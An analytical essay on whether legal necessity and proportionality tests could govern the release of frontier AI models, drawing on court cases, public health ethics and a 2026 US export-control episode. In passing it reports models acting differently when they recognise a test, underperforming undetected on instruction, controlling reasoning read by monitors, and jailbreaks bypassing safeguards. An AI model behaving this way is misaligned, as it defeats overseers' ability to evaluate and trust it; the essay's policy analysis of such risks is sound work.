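# Last Resort and Least Restrictive Alternative Tests for Releasing Frontier AI Models

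## What it means to release an AI model before its safety is established

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build these models and test each new one for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before putting it to use. Often the tests do not establish whether the model is safe. Someone then has to decide whether anyone may use a model that could help programmers, biologists and people who defend computer networks, but might also help somebody build a weapon or break into a hospital's systems.

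Law, medicine and research ethics all have necessity tests, which are rules that permit a risky or harmful act only if no less harmful act would achieve the same legitimate aim. Whether such a test could govern the release of a frontier model depends first on what it would take to establish that a model is safe, what "release" covers, and how developers currently decide whether to release a model.

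A system is unvalidated when the available evidence does not establish that its risks are acceptable in the intended use. An unvalidated system may turn out to be harmless. The label also depends on the use, because evidence that is enough to let a company's own engineers write code with a model may be far from enough for a public release.

### What validation would require

A developer validating a frontier model would need to know what the model can do, whether its safeguards work, and how it behaves when nobody is testing it.

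Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes capability tests against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons, including known ones. It crosses the higher threshold if it can replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon.

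The evidence on the lower threshold was mixed. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, while experts had averaged 0.221. But in a test of designing DNA fragments to evade synthesis companies' screening, it met every criterion for only one pathogen in ten, and Anthropic doubts that this test reliably predicts whether the designs would work biologically. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. Anthropic concluded that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and treated this one as if it had.

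Anthropic judged, again with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of the higher threshold. In June it had described the same decision for an earlier model, Mythos 5, as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the documents for the November successor in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He agreed that the new model is below the threshold, but objected that readers cannot tell what score would have put it above. The objection seems right, because if a developer has not said in advance which result would count as crossing the threshold, the final decision is a judgement call, however much data the developer has collected.

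Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the top that the test no longer separates them. Anthropic classed its test of automated influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because of saturation and partly because the model was working on simulated people. A version of the model without safeguards had scored in the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Saturation is not limited to this test. According to the Chinese business journalist 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, Anthropic acknowledged in August that its most concrete task-based tests had saturated.

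Safeguards such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers and block some of them) and checks on who gets access need tests of their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, acknowledges that refusal training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place, and that a few dozen harmful examples in later training are sometimes enough to undo it. Users can also get round it with a jailbreak, a request reworded or split into steps so that the model complies. Finding a jailbreak proves that a safeguard fails, but finding none proves much less, and Anthropic wrote only that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" in Fable 5.1.

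Safeguards can fail without being attacked. 吕 recounts that an internal setting at Anthropic switched off the biology classifier for about 50,000 outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, across about 133 million exchanges. The same setting switched off the logs, so the company's monitoring missed the gap for nearly a year. Jailbreak testing of the classifier would not have found it either. A later review found no evidence of actual misuse.

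Evidence about behaviour is the hardest to get, because a model may act differently when its input looks like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with much of the report but thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and inferred that it might have missed more.

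How much this matters is uncertain. *SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark that gives models hazardous tasks, some of which involve controlling a simulated robot. One open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they mentioned a possible test. This is a correlation, and a patchy one. Such remarks appeared in only 6% of the robot-control episodes with visible reasoning, and in one of these the model noted that it was probably in a simulation but still carried out a hazardous pour.

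A model's written remarks may also miss most of the effect of recognising a test, so Anthropic's researchers examine its internal states and score whether that recognition shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the share of audit transcripts meeting this standard rose from 35% for Mythos 5.1 to 43% for Mythos 5.2, yet the company gave little or no estimate of how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. There is also no single agreed quantity to estimate. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied open models and found that six measures of evaluation awareness barely correlated, so a reassuring score on one is weak evidence about the others.

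Developers have partial remedies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared how often the model remarked on being in a test during safety evaluations and during ordinary use, and found similar rates except in the jailbreak tests. This comparison detects only what the model puts into words. Anthropic, writing about its own audits, conceded that "simulated deployments are never perfect replicas of real ones".

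A model's safety results can improve even as the methods used to check them become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that the model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. It also reports that Astra was better able to control its written reasoning, which is the main thing OpenAI's monitors read, and could underperform undetected when testers told it to. Astra was also OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, and OpenAI released it after strengthening its protections. Two days before Astra's release, Anthropic had released its own model after raising its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

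### Forms of release, from narrow to wide

A deployment gate is a condition that a model must meet before anyone may use it, inside or outside the company that made it. Internal use matters because most models are first released to the developer's own staff. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system, "Model 2", that is more capable than Mythos 5. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes how the company uses it heavily to write software and automate engineering work. OpenAI now runs an alignment evaluation before internal use and can block that use based on the result.

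A company can switch off an internal model at once, but it can't as easily take back work the model has already done, such as code that engineers have merged or data used to train the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats irreversible threats from internal use as a separate category. It also rates catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as less likely in outside use than in internal use. Wider release is therefore not always more dangerous, because an internal model has few users but may work close to the company's most sensitive systems.

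Vetted access means releasing a model only to approved users with a defined need. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026 instead of making it generally available, and has since made vetted access a standing arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable is public and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply to use it. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers and then to more defenders. The developer can revoke a user's access at any time, but a user who has already found a software flaw with the model's help keeps that knowledge.

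When a developer offers public access through its own servers, anyone may use the model but nobody outside holds a copy, so the developer can keep adjusting it. Two months after launching Fable 5, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A developer can also tighten restrictions or withdraw the model completely. In June 2026 the US government effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the policy group ARI. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes both models as closed down when it was published. A shutdown would not undo harm that users had already done.

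Publishing the weights is the most far-reaching form of release. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Taking down the download page does not remove existing copies. The developer cannot monitor those copies or repair their safeguards, and any user can cheaply undo the refusal training with further training. Open models are not far behind the frontier. On the day Anthropic published its August report, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open model that came close to Claude Fable 5 in coding, by 吕's account.

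A developer can widen access to a model in stages, learn from each one, and narrow access again at any stage except the last, when the weights are published. Someone who doubts the test results therefore has more reason to worry about published weights than about a hosted model with the same scores.

### How developers decide now

A frontier safety framework is a company's published set of rules that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual design as two stages. The company first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting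 deployment. OpenAI's, for example, rules out deploying a model at the "High" level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and at "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development. Some companies' frameworks also let them consider what competitors have released. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. But in mid-2026, as ARI observed, no law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

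### Safety thresholds and necessity tests

The core of such a framework is a safety threshold, which limits how large the risk may be. If R(a) is the expected harm to others from an option a, and T is the limit, the developer may choose a when R(a) ≤ T. A necessity test instead compares the options that would achieve a given aim, and permits a only if none of the others has a lower R.

Suppose the aim is to let hospitals find flaws in their software before attackers do, and that either vetted access or public access to a new model would achieve it, but nothing else would. In this hypothetical case, vetted access carries a risk of 2 and public access a risk of 6. If the limit is 10, both options pass the threshold, but public access fails the necessity test. If the limit is 1, both fail the threshold, but vetted access still passes the necessity test. Because a very dangerous act can be necessary,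 legal versions of the test add a last step, balancing, to determine whether the gain justifies the harm.

Applying a threshold requires knowing the absolute size of the risk, which tests in 2026 often fail to establish, while a necessity test requires only ranking the release options by risk. Even without knowing whether Mythos 5.1 crosses a weapons threshold, we can tell that misuse is less likely if a few hundred vetted laboratories can use it than if everyone can. This is probably the best reason to take necessity tests seriously for unvalidated models.

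Ranking options by risk can also be hard. The comparator is the option a proposed release is judged against, and an obvious comparator for a new model is the old one. OpenAI found that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol but is harder to monitor. Which model exposes the public to less risk depends on how much weight each finding gets, so the ranking is about as uncertain as an estimate of absolute risk would have been.

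Some thresholds measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. In the policies that METR collected, OpenAI's "High" level for biology depends on how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, and Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. These comparisons are easy to confuse with necessity tests, but they do not consider whether the developer could have achieved the same benefit more safely.

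Under a risk threshold, a developer may release a model without naming any benefit, as long as the risk is low enough. A necessity test would make the developer state an aim and defend it. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had set its safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Under a necessity test, the company would have to justify the speed separately, by explaining who would lose what if it waited another three months.

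Necessity tests come from fields where the people involved have quite different relationships to one another. The last row of the table adds the release of a frontier model for comparison.

| Field | Who acts | Who bears the risk or burden | Who consents | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights law (limits on liberty) | The state | The person whose liberty the state limits | Nobody: the state imposes the limit | Legislators or officials, with review by a court |
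| Bioethics (unproven treatment) | A doctor, with a drug from its manufacturer | The patient | The patient, or someone acting for the patient | The doctor and the manufacturer, usually with a regulator's permission |
| Research ethics (studies on people) | The researcher | Mainly the participants | The participants | An ethics committee, before the study begins |
| Release of a frontier model | The developer | Users, and people who never use the model | Users accept terms of service; others have no say | Mostly the developer |

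A patient who takes an unproven drug bears most of the risk, may benefit from it and has consented to it. If someone used a frontier model to attack a hospital's network, the attack would harm people who had not consented. Research ethics is a closer comparison because a body other than the researcher decides whether a study goes ahead, but it also relies on the participants' consent. In human rights law, as in a model release, the people who bear the burden need not have agreed to it. But the necessity test in human rights law protects people from a state that wants to restrict them, whereas a developer that releases a model exposes people to a risk.

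## The least restrictive alternative rule and the steps of proportionality

When a state limits somebody's liberty, the necessity test becomes the least restrictive alternative rule, which requires the state to choose the measure that restricts people least among those that would work. Courts seldom apply this rule by itself. In Germany, Canada, the UK and many other countries, it is one step of proportionality, the test judges use to decide whether a limit on a right is lawful. Judges have used proportionality in disputes as different as those over pharmacy licences and police use of facial recognition.

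Proportionality has four steps, and a measure must pass all of them. The measure must have a legitimate aim, important enough to justify limiting a right. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps achieve the aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no measure that restricts the right less would achieve the aim. The last step is balancing, where the court decides whether the gain justifies the harm, even though nothing milder would work.

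### How courts apply the steps

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *BVerfG 7, 377 Apotheken-decision* (1958) contains an early and very clear version of the necessity step. Bavaria allowed a new pharmacy to open only if the public needed it and it would not badly damage nearby pharmacies' finances. The court treated this as a limit on the constitutional right to choose an occupation, and sorted such limits by how much they interfere with that right. Rules about how people do their work interfere least. Requirements such as training and examinations interfere more, because they keep some people out. Conditions that applicants cannot influence, such as how many pharmacies a town already has, interfere most.

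The legislature must stay at the lowest level that works. It may move up only if it can show that measures at the level below would very probably fail to deal with the danger. For conditions that applicants cannot influence, the danger must be provable or highly probable and must threaten an interest of paramount importance. The court suspected that such conditions often protect existing businesses from competition, a purpose it said could never justify them. It concluded, in a passage reproduced on the German law students' site juraexamen.info, that the constitution required freedom to open a pharmacy without such conditions.

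The Supreme Court of Canada decided the country's leading case, *R. v. Oakes* (1986), on suitability. Prosecutors had charged Oakes with possessing a narcotic for the purpose of trafficking, and the law then required anyone caught with a narcotic to prove that they did not mean to sell it. The judges accepted that fighting the drug trade was important enough to justify limiting the presumption of innocence. But they found it irrational to infer from possession of a small amount of a drug that the person meant to sell it. The law therefore failed the suitability test, and the Court did not need to consider whether a less restrictive law would have worked.

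The court also wrote that a law should impair a right "as little as possible", but it softened this later in 1986. According to Simon Fraser University's *The Oakes Test*, the judges in *Edwards Books* allowed legislatures a reasonable margin instead of holding them to a precise line. A government now has to show that its law falls within a range of reasonable options, and that no less restrictive one would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner", as Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* explains. The department knows of only one case, *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016), in which the Supreme Court found that a measure passed every other step but failed at balancing. Canadian judges probably do much of their weighing earlier, when they decide which alternatives are reasonable.

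International law has a similar test. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, lets states limit some rights where this is "necessary". In spring 1984, the American Association for the International Commission of Jurists (AAICJ) convened 31 experts in international law in Siracusa, Italy, to work out what such clauses require, a meeting recorded in the AAICJ's *Siracusa Principles*. Under their text, circulated as the United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), a necessary limitation responds to a pressing public or social need, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. The state may use no more restrictive means than the purpose requires.

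The experts set a stricter standard for public emergencies, when a state suspends some rights altogether. The state must first find that ordinary limitations would be inadequate. It must also be responding to an actual, clear, present or imminent danger, and may not act "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". The principles are an expert interpretation of the treaty and do not bind states by themselves.

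The UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) shows how much judges can disagree while applying the same test. In October 2009 the Treasury had barred the UK's financial sector from dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. At the necessity step, Lord Reed asked whether the government could have used a less intrusive measure "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective". All nine judges approved his statement of the four steps, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013), and the judgment in a later sanctions case, *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport*, attributes them to him. Lord Sumption, writing for the majority, asked simply whether "a less intrusive measure could have been used", as quoted in an earlier UK Human Rights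 Blog post (2013).

The judges split five to four over the result, with Lord Reed in the minority. The majority found that the risk was inherent in banking and no greater at Bank Mellat than at comparable banks, so singling out one bank was arbitrary and out of proportion to any good it could do. The minority gave the Treasury wide discretion and thought it had sound reasons for leaving the other Iranian banks alone. The majority objected mainly to the singling out, rather than to the Treasury overlooking a milder measure, so a ban on all comparable banks would have answered the objection better even though it would have restricted more people.

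### Strict scrutiny in the United States

The US Supreme Court has never openly adopted proportionality. When a law burdens a fundamental right such as political speech, or treats people differently by race, the Court applies strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and the law to be narrowly tailored to it. For many of these laws, the government must show that it has chosen the least restrictive means. The Court applies a much easier test to most other laws.

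In *Illinois Elections Board v. Socialist Workers Party* (1979), the Court struck down a rule that required a new party to collect more signatures to stand in Chicago than in the whole of Illinois. The state already accepted the smaller number for statewide elections, so it could hardly need a larger one for a single city. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but worried about the test. According to UK Human Rights Blog, he warned that a judge with a little imagination can think of a slightly less restrictive alternative in almost any case, and so strike down almost any law. Lord Reed quoted him in 2013 and added that this is easiest for a judge who does not know the practicalities and is indifferent to cost.

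Strict scrutiny has no separate balancing step. If the interest is compelling and no milder means would serve it, courts normally uphold the law, however heavy its burden. American judges do weigh burdens against gains, but as part of deciding which interests are compelling and whether an alternative would work well enough. The missing step could matter a great deal for the release of an AI model, because a very dangerous release can still be necessary.

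### Psychiatric confinement and public health

The best-known application of the rule to psychiatry is *Lake v. Cameron* (1966), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In September 1962 a policeman found 60-year-old Catherine Lake wandering the city. Doctors diagnosed a brain disease associated with ageing, and a court committed her to Saint Elizabeths, a psychiatric hospital with about 8,000 patients. A psychiatrist later testified that she was no danger to others, that she needed "attention" but not constant medical supervision, and that he would not object to her living in a nursing home.

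The appeals court voted five to four to send the case back and told the lower court to look for alternatives. A new statute allowed judges to order any course of treatment in the best interests of the patient or the public. Chief Judge Bazelon wrote that confinement for a patient's own protection "should not go beyond what is necessary". He suggested visits from nurses, day care, foster care and an identity card so that the police could take Lake home. He also held that the government should search for alternatives, because Lake had no means of finding out what existed.

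Judge Burger, dissenting, replied that nobody had yet identified an alternative that would work and that courts are not equipped to survey a city's social services. He thought the identity card was foolish, since people had already molested Lake on her walks. Burger and Bazelon disagreed over whether an alternative must already exist before it counts against confinement. Bazelon did not fully resolve this question, because he declined to say what should happen if the search found nothing. Most US jurisdictions now require the state to consider alternatives before confining someone in a psychiatric hospital, although the Supreme Court has not endorsed the requirement.

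Public health officials face the same kind of choice for whole populations. Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, proposed five conditions for a policy that overrides a value such as liberty or privacy:

- **Effectiveness:** the policy will probably protect public health.
- **Proportionality:** its probable benefits outweigh the values it infringes.
- **Necessity:** no less troubling strategy would achieve the goal.
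- **Least infringement:** officials keep the infringement as small as they can.
- **Public justification:** officials explain the policy to the people it affects, whenever possible.

The paper uses "proportionality" to mean only the balancing step of the legal test. Its example of necessity is tuberculosis, where patients who stop treatment early can go on infecting others. If paying patients to finish treatment works, officials should prefer it to detaining them. Supporters of detention must believe in good faith, for reasons they can defend, that coercion is necessary, but in many contexts they do not have to try the alternatives first.

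The conditions can also justify compulsion. Childress and his co-authors easily accept mandatory HIV screening of donated blood, because recipients cannot protect themselves. They reject screening everyone, whether the screening is voluntary or mandatory. The conditions require officials to explain their decisions to the public. The four legal steps include no real equivalent, although a government has to give reasons in court once somebody sues.

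The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, arranged a state's options as an "intervention ladder" in a 2007 report on public health. At the bottom, the state does nothing or only monitors the situation. On successive rungs it provides information, enables a choice (by building cycle lanes, for instance), changes the default, offers incentives, imposes disincentives such as taxes, restricts choice and finally eliminates it. Higher rungs require stronger justification. The ladder is similar to the German court's system of levels.

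The forms of release for an AI model make a similar ladder, from internal use through vetted access and public access to published weights, but the higher rungs expose other people to risk instead of limiting their liberty. Under a least dangerous alternative rule on the German pattern, a developer could widen access only after showing that the narrower form would very probably fail to achieve the aim. The developer would still have to compare the actual risks, because a ladder sorts options by kind, and an option's kind is an imperfect guide to its burden. The Nuffield ladder places a ruinous tax below a trivial ban, for example, and Anthropic rates catastrophe from misaligned behaviour as more likely in internal use than in outside use.

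The bioethicists Allen and Selgelid later argued that necessity and least infringement are logically the same condition, so listing both causes confusion. Childress and his co-authors had partly conceded this by writing that least infringement could be a corollary of necessity. Allen and Selgelid also objected that the rule can exclude good policies that combine several measures to achieve more than any one would alone. Suppose that food labels and a sugar tax both reduce obesity. Taken literally, the rule allows only the labels, which are less restrictive. Allen and Selgelid would keep the rule for cases where officials want one measure for one goal. Another solution is to treat the labels and tax together as a single option, which the rule doesn't exclude because it achieves more than labels alone.

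Byskov pointed out a different ambiguity in "least restrictive", which can refer to how much freedom people lose (a quantitative reading) or how much the lost freedom matters (a qualitative one). A short curfew for a whole city may be more restrictive than months of isolation for a few patients on one reading but not on the other. "Least dangerous" is similarly ambiguous, because one form of release may make small frauds common while another carries a remote chance of a catastrophe.

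### Which options the necessity step removes

Suppose an infectious disease has reached a town and the government can choose one of three quarantine plans. The numbers are invented, and "burden" is a score for the total loss of liberty.

| Plan | Cases prevented | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 50 |
| C | 95 | 60 |

Plan B fails the necessity test because plan A prevents just as many cases at a fifth of the burden. Plan C passes, despite having the highest burden, because neither of the others prevents 95 cases. In general, if E is how far an option achieves the aim and B is its burden, the necessity step removes option x only if some available option y has E(y) ≥ E(x) and B(y) < B(x), meaning that y achieves the aim at least as well with less burden. If an option has a higher burden than the alternatives but achieves the aim better, only balancing can reject it.

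The definition of the aim is therefore very important. If the government aims to prevent at least 90 cases, plan A falls short and plan C is necessary. If it aims to prevent at least 80, plan C is needlessly strict. Canadian courts try to limit how far a government can define its aim to fit the plan it prefers. Department of Justice Canada notes that they distrust abstract aims and do not accept an aim that merely describes the chosen means.

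The softer versions of the test can also change the result. A Canadian judge might find that plan A achieves the aim "in a real and substantial manner" and reject plan C. Lord Reed would have to decide whether losing 15 of the 95 cases is an unacceptable compromise. Either judge would in effect be balancing 15 infections against 50 points of burden. These versions can reject more options than the strict one, but they are harder to apply without value judgements.

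Balancing also requires a comparator. Let v be the value of preventing one case, measured in points of burden. Plan C is better than doing nothing if 95v > 60, which means v must be above about 0.63. It is better than plan A only if 15v > 50, which means v must be above about 3.3. At v = 1, plan C has a net benefit of 35 and plan A has one of 70. A court that compared plan C only with no quarantine would approve it, even though plan A has twice the net benefit. The court should instead ask whether preventing 15 more cases justifies the extra 50 points of burden.

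The same problem arises when risk to others takes the place of burden. The earlier example of hospitals searching for flaws in their software assumed that vetted access and public access would both achieve the aim. But vetted access might reach 80 hospitals at a risk of 2, while public access reached 95 at a risk of 6. Public access would then pass the strict necessity test, which can rule out risks that bring no added benefit but can't determine whether reaching 15 more hospitals justifies the added risk. A developer that defined its aim as reaching every hospital would find the widest release necessary nearly every time. The test also requires agreement on which alternatives are available, which is itself disputed for AI models.

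### Alexy's weight formula

Some people would prefer not to weigh rights against other goods at all. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose that future AI systems predict which of their plans might violate rights such as life and property, and discard those plans before acting. They think the goal for civilian systems can be to eliminate such infringements entirely. This rule may work for clear violations, but it could not govern model releases, because nearly every form of release carries some chance of harming somebody and would be forbidden if any such chance were enough to rule it out.

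The best-known attempt to make the weighing orderly comes from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy. He starts from the principle that the more a measure interferes with one right, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing right or interest. His weight formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top line concerns the right the measure limits, and the bottom line concerns the right or interest it protects. I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the limited right, and I₂ is how seriously the protected right or interest would suffer without the measure. A₁ and A₂ are abstract weights, which reflect how important each right or interest is apart from the case. R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the factual premises on each side.

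Alexy scores interference and abstract weight as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). He scores a premise as reliable (1), plausible (½) or not evidently false (¼). If W is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If W is below 1, the measure passes. If W equals 1, there is a stalemate and the legislature may choose.

If liberty and health have equal abstract weights, those weights cancel out in the assessment of plan C. The quarantine would seriously interfere with liberty (4), and nobody doubts this (1). The disease is a serious threat to health (4), but the prediction that plan C would prevent 95 cases is only plausible (½). Then W = (4 × 1) / (4 × ½) = 2, and the plan is disproportionate. If better studies made the prediction reliable (1), W would fall to 1 and the government could choose the plan. If plan A's interference counts as light (1) and its evidence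 is equally weak, its W is 1 / (4 × ½) = ½, and it is proportionate.

Critics object that nobody can measure these things. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that balancing has no rational standards, so judges weigh interests either arbitrarily or out of unexamined habit. Justice Scalia of the US Supreme Court compared weighing such different interests to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. On this view, Alexy's numbers only hide a judge's preferences.

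Alexy replied that people can make rough comparisons and defend them with reasons. A health warning on cigarette packets is a light interference with a tobacco company's freedom to do business, while a complete ban on tobacco would be a serious one. The danger of smoking to health is serious. Few people would call these classifications arbitrary, and they imply that the warning is justified. Alexy argued that the two sides need no natural common unit because the judge assesses both from the standpoint of the same constitution. The numbers illustrate the structure of the argument, but its conclusion depends on how well judgements such as "light" and "serious" can be defended.

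This answer works well for easy cases. It is less convincing for hard ones, where people disagree about the classification itself, as the judges in the UK Supreme Court did over one Iranian bank. The formula helps locate a disagreement but does not resolve it. Petersen, in *Alexy and the "German" Model of Proportionality*, concludes that Alexy's reconstruction of the German constitutional court's case law is only partly accurate.

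Applied to AI, the scale also has the problem that it stops at "serious". A model that helped a criminal rob one family and a model that helped start a pandemic could both score 4. Alexy allows finer scales, but a scale long enough to include a pandemic would give a possible pandemic enormous weight even on poor evidence. The result would then depend heavily on how the scale treats remote chances.

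### Certainty and thin evidence

Under Alexy's other rule of balancing, the more heavily an interference with a right weighs, the more certain its premises must be. His formula gives the same result. If the danger is serious, the abstract weights are equal and the interference itself is certain, the measure is disproportionate unless R₂ is at least I₁/4. A light interference then needs premises that are not evidently false (¼), a moderate one needs plausible premises (½), and a serious one needs reliable premises (1).

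In the German pharmacy judgment, the court likewise demanded the strongest proof for the most intrusive conditions. Other courts are more lenient. Department of Justice Canada reports that judges may accept reason and logic instead of scientific evidence where that evidence is inconclusive, or does not exist and could not be developed. According to UK Human Rights Blog, even evidence that is not very convincing may be enough to support a ban in European and British public health cases, such as those on cigarette restrictions. These courts seem to recognise that a government that waits for reliable evidence will sometimes act too late.

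Evidence about frontier models is often thin, so Alexy's rule would have a large effect on them. Suppose a government wants to stop a release because the model might help someone make a biological weapon, but the evidence for this is only plausible. If a complete ban is a serious interference with the freedom of the developer and its users, it scores 4 / (4 × ½) = 2 and fails. A three-month delay might count as a moderate interference, which would score 1. On this reading, weak evidence can support mild restrictions but not severe ones.

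But a release also interferes with people if it exposes them to a serious risk they have not accepted. Their safety then goes on the top line of the formula, and the benefits of the release go on the bottom. If the danger and the benefits are both serious but only plausible, W = (4 × ½) / (4 × ½) = 1, and the developer may choose. If the benefits are only moderate, W = 2 and the release is not justified. So under Alexy's formula, the same weak evidence of danger can rule out either a government ban or the release itself, depending on which one has to be justified.

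## Who must justify: the party that restricts a release or the party that imposes the risk

Courts use the least restrictive alternative rule to protect people from the state. If applied unchanged to AI releases, it would protect the developer and its users. Only the regulator would have to justify its position, by showing that no less restrictive measure would work. Potential harm to people from the model would count only as part of the regulator's case for the restriction.

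A deployment gate needs the "least dangerous alternative" rule, which requires the developer to show that no safer option, such as vetted access or waiting, would achieve its aim.

| | Least restrictive alternative rule | Least dangerous alternative rule |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a justification | A limit on the release | The release |
| Who must justify it | The government | The developer |
| Whom the rule protects | The developer and its users | Everyone the model puts at risk |
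| What happens if the evidence is inconclusive | The release goes ahead | The developer keeps to a safer option |

The last row matters most for unvalidated systems, because the evidence about them is inconclusive by definition.

### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the US government restricted two models that Anthropic had already released, which provides a real case for testing the least restrictive alternative rule. Early that month President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security that rejected any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models (quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, 2026). The order instead asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of testing before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*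 (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners who defend computer networks. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export control law, which governs what American companies may supply to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody.

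Whether the ban was suitable depends on how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, described it as making a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. If so, the ban barely reduced what an attacker could do. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders have only Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account.

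Even if the danger was real, Commerce had narrower options on 12 June, such as exempting Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls covering these employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Commerce granted the exemption two weeks later, and it is hard to see why it could not have done so at once.

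Commerce could also have named fewer countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order covered foreigners from every country. A shorter list might not have kept the models online, because Anthropic could not verify users' nationalities. Restricting access to approved organisations would probably have worked better for Mythos 5, since Anthropic had chosen that model's customers itself.

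The obvious narrower measure for Fable 5 was a better safeguard, but on 12 June Anthropic had yet to train the new classifier, which took place over the following weeks. It could have left the model running while it worked on a repair, blocked many more cybersecurity requests in the meantime, or taken the model down. Blocking more requests sounds feasible, because Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to an older model, but nobody has shown that Anthropic could have done it overnight.

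The government defends the order by saying it tried something milder first. An official told Axios that the administration had failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats the remark. Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and Rozenshtein summarises his account of the order as "a reluctant last resort". Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out a related case for stopping access first and settling the technical dispute later.

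This is a fair argument for suspending Fable 5 for a few days. It is weaker for an order without a published end date. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* observed that Commerce had not publicly said what Anthropic must do to remove the threat. The argument is weaker still for Mythos 5, because a way around Fable 5's safeguards is little evidence about whether a few trusted partners would misuse a different version.

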